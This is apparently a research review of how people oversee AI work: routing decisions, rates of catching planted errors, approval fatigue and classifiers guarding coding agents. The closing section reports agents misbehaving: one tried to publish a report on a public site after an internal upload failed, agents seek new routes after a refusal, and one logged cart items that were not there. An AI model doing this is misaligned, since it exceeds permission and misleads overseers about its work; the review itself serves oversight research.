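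Some organisations already work this way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. The teams that used an AI judge to score outputs also had people review them. The judge sent low-confidence cases to experts, and the teams took a random sample of the confident ones for human review.

Wang and colleagues cite two more figures from the same study, on 86 deployed systems: 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate them. However, only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. The evaluation question let respondents choose several methods, so it shows that 74% used human evaluation, but not that they relied on it most. It also covered checks made during development, so it doesn't show what share of finished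 outputs people read. Pan and colleagues collected the answers between July and October 2025, largely through events and professional networks, and describe their findings as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to test whether reviewers should see the AI's prediction and whether they should make the final decision on every case. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers.

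People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. When the AI was confident, they also did worse than if they had followed its answer, but when it gave a 50% chance, they were right 62% of the time.

The reduced effort lowered accuracy only modestly. The main problem was that participants trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for getting people to weigh the AI's predictions properly.

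From these results the researchers worked out which arrangement should be most accurate, and tested it against others on a new group of participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% |

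Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases where it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest with the AI's prediction in front of them. Showing them the prediction made no significant difference, and almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people.

This policy gives a case to a person only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right, which is sensible when all errors are equally bad. The insurer may care more about wrongly refusing a claim than wrongly paying one, and would then want people to check refusals at higher levels of confidence. The participants were also amateurs with no claim file or professional training. Still, giving a person the last word on everything produced more errors in this experiment than leaving people out, so we can't assume it is the cautious choice.

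### Routing in breast screening

Sweden's national breast screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. A trial there used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 53,000 women to AI-supported screening and about 53,000 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

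In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists read the images.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. The rest were found between screening rounds. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Reading workload fell by 44%. Giving every examination one reading instead of two would cut it by 50%, so only a small minority of examinations can have gone to a second radiologist.

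This trial is the strongest evidence for routing in real use, but it tested a cautious form in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if low-risk mammograms went unread. It also can't separate the benefit of routing from that of the software's help with reading. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

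An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), shows why the score worked so well for routing and where it could fail. It applied an AI system to past examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. The AI gave its top score, 10 out of 10, to 80% of the cancers but only about 9% of the examinations without cancer. That is far better than in the insurer's example, where 80% of the errors were in 30% of the drafts. But the AI gave the top score to 93% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening and only 40% of those that appeared later. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time, but a score can still work much better on the cases people already catch than on the ones they miss. The insurer would have the same problem if it estimated h only from errors its own reviewers had found.

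### Independent judgements

Routing leaves the AI's confident errors unread. They can be caught, with more staff time, if a claims handler decides each claim without seeing the AI's draft and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. Suppose each claim is either paid or refused, and handlers get 10% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with 36 of its 40 wrong drafts and 96 of its 960 correct ones. If the senior colleague settles all 132 disagreements correctly, only 4 errors go uncaught. If the 40 claims the AI got wrong are also hard for handlers, and they get half of them wrong, 20 errors go uncaught.

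Judges who work independently still make many of the same mistakes. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of Danish screening, found that the first radiologist to read each scan detected 63.7% of cancers. Two equally good readers whose misses were unrelated would together detect 87%. In the study, two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%, partly because some cancers were hard or impossible for anyone to see.

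An AI may add more than a second person would, because it tends to miss different cases than people do. Another Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, compared an AI with the radiologists who read each mammogram first, at about the same false alarm rate. The AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the radiologists flagged 1,291. The AI flagged more of the cancers that were found only after screening (117 against 39), but fewer of those found at screening. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, since a cancer counted as found at screening only if the human reading process had found it.

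To benefit from these differences, an organisation has to collect both judgements before sharing either. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists did not see the AI's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It also matters who settles disagreements, which in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment was left to the participants themselves.

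When a person combines their own judgement with an AI's, the AI's advice helps less the more information the two share, according to a theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same test result, for example, the doctor may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence and so count the test twice. In the model, when the overlap is large, the advice makes the person's decisions worse, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

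### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and tended to hurt when the AI was better. Results were more favourable for creating content than for making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's.

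Later results broadly fit this pattern. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Swedish trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

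As the AI improves, fewer cases remain where a person is the better judge. Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage results, without testing new participants, to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web access replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be right 86.7% of the time, against 86.4% for the model alone. If people decided every case with the model's prediction in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

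## How many errors people find when they review AI work

The insurer's 60% detection rate was an assumption. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers plant mistakes in AI outputs and see how reviewers respond. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

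Physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The group with error-free advice put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

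These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these physicians may not have seen the errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which could come from any source. A physician who read the same mistakes in a colleague's notes might have done just as badly. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may be because correct recommendations helped physicians, not because wrong ones harmed their performance. A better design would give two groups of physicians the same recommendations, telling one group that an AI wrote them and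 the other that a colleague did, and give a third group no recommendations. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of believing that the advice comes from an AI, while comparing physicians who got wrong advice with the third group would show how much harm the wrong information does.

### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied the label in this way with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right, so the fair grade was 2. A teacher who kept the 5 would therefore be off by three points. The researchers told each teacher,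 at random, that the suggested grade came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own grade. The table shows how far teachers' grades were from the fair grade on average.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (student deserved 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (student deserved 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

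For harsh grades, labelling them as an AI's rather than a colleague's widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. The margin of error there is too wide to rule out an effect of the same size, but an analysis of both versions together found that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

The results largely support the objection to the Qazi trial. Teachers' grades were 1.38 points from the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But we can't attribute the whole 1.38 points to the suggested grade, because no group graded without one. Some teachers may grade four right answers out of five below 8 even without a suggestion.

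The label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It added between 0.44 and 0.53 points to the gap for harsh grades in each group. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. The margins of error overlap for some comparisons, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

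The teachers who deferred to the AI did so even though they rated it below a human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI after grading, and still rated a harsh AI as less able than a colleague.

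### Wrong suggestions in medical images and messages

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy far more in an older experiment with radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, as reported by Sánchez.

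| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures measure choosing the right category rather than finding cancers, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But later studies of medical images also found that experience protects against wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI, but only 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time either way. In *The Influence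 of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading AI output nearly halved accuracy on malignant cases among radiologists early in their training, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

The medical task closest to the insurer's is checking AI drafts of replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with each error adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That is a detection rate of 25% to 35%, or slightly more if some physicians noticed an error but only partly fixed it. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply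 containing an error.

### Reviewing code and data analysis

Programmers can ask an AI to write assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's result is correct. Reviewing a one-line assertion ought to be easier than reviewing the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, about half of them wrong, next to a short function that they could assume was correct. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.90 for the insurer's reviewers.

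The results behind the average vary widely between functions. The figures below come from three of the 26 functions, and each percentage is based on only about a dozen judgements.

| What the function does | Wrong assertion rejected | Correct assertion rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks three numbers against a short list of conditions | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |
| Matches up brackets | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
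| Lists the items that two lists share | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |

Reviewers did well on the first function, where they could compare each part of the assertion with a stated condition and see that a condition was missing. On the bracket function, they caught most of the errors only because they rejected nearly everything. On the shared-items function, they accepted nearly everything. The wrong assertion there looks plausible and fails only when the first list contains the same item twice.

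The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking how sure they were would not have helped to find the missed errors. Time was more informative, since they spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught.

Errors are even harder to find when reviewers haven't been asked to look for them. In the 14 AI-assisted coding sessions observed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named some.

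People without programming skills have to judge an AI's data analysis from its written explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight such explanations. They warned participants each time that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its method in their own words, and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. Many of the flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. One was that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining peaks in sales, and most participants missed it.

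Code review was unreliable before AI wrote the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. Researchers have found little sign that more bugs escape review when AI writes the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared changes that projects had accepted from AI agents and from people, and in only one of the quarters it examined found a significant difference in how often they introduced bugs.

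These field results measure the errors that escape review, p × (1 − d), so a low rate could mean either that reviewers catch most mistakes or that the AI makes few. The experiments with planted errors measure d directly, but in artificial conditions.

### Legal and research text

Lawyers have let many AI errors through. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. Even the leading firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in 2026 for a filing full of AI errors, according to AEI, an American think tank. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing.

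A fabricated citation is also one of the easier errors to find. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) quotes a US federal appeals court reminding lawyers in March 2026 that checking citations "is easier now than ever". It is harder to notice that a real case does not support the point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking legal research tools about an insanity defence and getting a reasonable-sounding answer, but the case it cited said something else. A search would have confirmed that the case existed, so the error could be found only by reading it.

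Researchers have the same difficulty with their own papers. Maxim Topaz, who led the study of fabricated references in biomedical papers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool had inserted one into a paper he had submitted, and that it was discovered only when the journal asked about it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people use an AI literature review tool for about 15 minutes. The tool makes users approve each stage before it continues. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. The researchers did not test whether the summaries were right, so the result shows that some people are willing to skip checks, but not how many errors they would miss.

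### Why people miss errors

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when one could have found the error. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. The teachers had such evidence, a list showing which answers were right. Some of the things that make over-reliance more likely would also affect people who check human work.

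**Errors are rare.** People searching for something, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. One explanation, from signal detection theory, is that people may tire of raising false alarms and demand more evidence before objecting. If only 1% of the insurer's drafts were wrong and reviewers kept their present threshold, they would catch 6 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 drafts and raise about 50 false alarms. If they raised their threshold until they caught only 3 of the 10, false alarms would fall to about 8, though their sensitivity (d′) would still be 1.90.

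Routing could produce the same effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when AI sends them a list with more cancers than usual. About 11% of the insurer's routed drafts are wrong, compared with about 1% of the confident ones. Reviewers who sample the confident drafts might therefore catch fewer than 60% of the errors in them, and underestimate how many errors the AI makes.

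For this reason, reviewers probably did better in the experiments above than they would in practice. The error rates were higher than most organisations would accept. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of the drafts, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. About half of the items given to the physicians in the Qazi trial and to the programmers contained errors.

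**Fluent text can seem true even when it is wrong.** *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had AI models write legal judgments for the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. All the models scored zero for their use of legal provisions, but the writing was so polished that even the expert jury at first thought the judgments were legally valid. Explanations can also mislead. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, an explanation that left out one of an assertion's conditions made programmers more confident than no explanation did, but no more accurate. However, Sánchez found no medical study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

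**People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it and interpret the evidence to fit.** DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well for both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but doctors did not notice that it had no effect. The researchers had earlier found similar results with lay people.

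Anchoring also affects which checks people make. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers judged an assertion wrong, they tried an example that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the assertion was wrong. A reviewer who starts out believing an output may never try the test that would show it is wrong.

**Checking declines after a run of correct outputs.** Someone who has read fifty good drafts has less reason to expect a fault in the next one. This is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but they had no comparison group without those ten, so we can't tell how much difference the suggestions made. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how much they verified AI output at 4.2 out of 5, against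 2.8 for those who had never come across any. Bad experiences may make people check more, or people who check more may find more fabrications.

**Omissions are easy to overlook.** Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that people who work with automated advice are less likely to notice problems the automation failed to address, such as a missing test. When Virk and Liu's participants reviewed an AI's choice of factors for predicting sales, none named the factors it should have added.

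### What happens as the AI improves

Because people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a better AI does not reduce escaped errors as much as its error rate suggests. Suppose the insurer's AI improves from 4% wrong drafts to 1%, and detection falls from 60% to 30%. These are illustrative figures, per 1,000 drafts:

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Drafts read per error caught |
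|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now: 4% wrong, 60% detected | 40 | 24 | 16 | 42 |
| Better AI, still 60% detected | 10 | 6 | 4 | 167 |
| Better AI, 30% detected | 10 | 3 | 7 | 333 |
| Better AI, nobody reviews | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |

The AI makes 75% fewer errors, but the number of errors that get past review falls by only 56%, from 16 to 7. Customers are still better off. The review achieves much less, though, because reviewers read as many drafts as before but remove only 3 errors instead of 24.

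An improvement in the AI can backfire only if its new error rate is still above the old rate of escaped errors. At present 1.6% of drafts go out wrong. If the AI's error rate falls below that, customers receive fewer wrong decisions even if reviewers catch nothing. But if the error rate falls only to 2% and detection drops to 20%, 1.6% of drafts still go out wrong (2% × 0.80). The insurer can find out whether detection has dropped that far only by measuring it again after each improvement.

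### When reviewers do well

People find errors much more easily when they have something quick and reliable to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, human review fixed nearly nine in ten of the affected notes. Errors were common in that study, and the prevalence effect suggests that people find more of them when they are common. A misheard word also often looks out of place in its sentence. According to *For the record*, omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI-written notes too.

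The layout of an output can make comparison easier. When Virk and Liu broke the AI's explanations into clearly separated steps, eight of nine participants noticed that it had tested a single price when asked about a range, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. When each step also included alternative methods, four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. The separated steps helped much less with other flaws.

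Expertise is a less dependable protection. It helped radiologists, who can form their own view of a scan within seconds. Among Kaufman and colleagues' programmers, neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. The teachers with postgraduate degrees deferred more to the AI's harsh grades. Experts make little use of their knowledge if they only read the AI's answer and judge whether it sounds right. In the think-aloud sessions, programmers were wrong in 11 of 50 cases, and seven of those 11 were among the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition.

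People don't necessarily check work better when they think an AI produced it, either. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The study did not measure how many faults they found. An explicit warning may help a little more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not receive one.

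## Approving and watching an AI agent while it acts

An agent's mistakes can take effect while it is still working, and they may not be visible in what it delivers. For example, a coding agent can install unsafe software or open private files while writing good code. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats approving an agent's actions as a separate task from reviewing its code.

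People supervise an agent's work in four main ways, and often combine them:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Allows or refuses each command before it runs | The prompt doesn't show the harm, or the person has stopped reading prompts |
| Approve a plan | Reads the intended steps, then edits, accepts or rejects them | The agent meets an obstacle and does something the plan didn't mention |
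| Watch and interrupt | Follows the work and stops it if it goes wrong | The action finishes before the person reacts |
| Inspect the record | Reads the log and the result afterwards | The damage has already happened |

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default. In its manual mode, it still stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A long task can bring hundreds of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that in most products these prompts show little more than the raw command on a single line.

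Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If three commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of all commands. Users' efforts to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of carelessness. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

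*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the approval prompt didn't reveal what the command would do in 31, with some reports involving both. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

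### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place.

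The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

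Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved commands fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they stopped noticing danger or became less willing to refuse commands.

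### How much the experiment proves

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The result also depends on how obvious the dangerous commands were.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these figures, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

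Two experiments by other researchers found that people caught far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these. Most of them allowed one of the seven, phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might reasonably welcome. Excluding it raises the figure to 68%.

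For another 44 participants, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and prompted them about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9%. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people stricter, at least in sessions of a few minutes.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should show. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user had said the auditor could receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name were fine, but the agent had earlier filled the file with raw invoice data.

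Each version of the prompt went to 20 volunteers. We calculated d′ from each group's combined decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
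| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 s |

With more information, people got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. But they took at least twice as long over each request with the full log or the rearranged facts as with the short description. The benefit of rearranging the log is uncertain, because the margin of error for the difference in unsafe approvals includes zero.

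Bad requests were far more common in these two experiments than in real work, so the prevalence effect suggests that people would catch a larger share of them than they would on the job. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a run of ordinary ones, which is more realistic. The 13.6% figure may not apply to a supervisor's own staff, who may know the systems well or see clearer prompts. Still, in all three experiments, people who approved actions one at a time from an ordinary prompt let through at least 40% of the bad ones.

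Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

That comparison is weaker than the experiment, because the rates depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and five in each cause serious harm. If the system flags 80 manual sessions and 208 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and may prefer manual approval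 for their riskiest work.

Auto mode is now the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, but Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the experiment, which tested people during routine approvals, whereas someone who stops for one important change has time to find out what the command will do.

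### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take an action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out its intended steps and the user can edit or approve them before anything happens. A user can often tell whether a plan matches what they want without understanding each command. They also read one document instead of dealing with dozens of interruptions.

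The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they find the mistakes in them. A user may reject a sound plan because they want a detail changed or have thought of something better.

An agent can also strongly influence the larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, but the result gives little reason to expect that specialists would resist if the agent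 argued equally well for a bad option.

Plan approval helps most when the plan or the task setup is at fault, as in more than half of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced. It can't cover what the agent does when a step fails. In one incident at Anthropic, a plan to upload a report would have looked fine, but Claude couldn't upload the report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

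Refusing an action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal.

### Checking the record afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visits.

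In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two.

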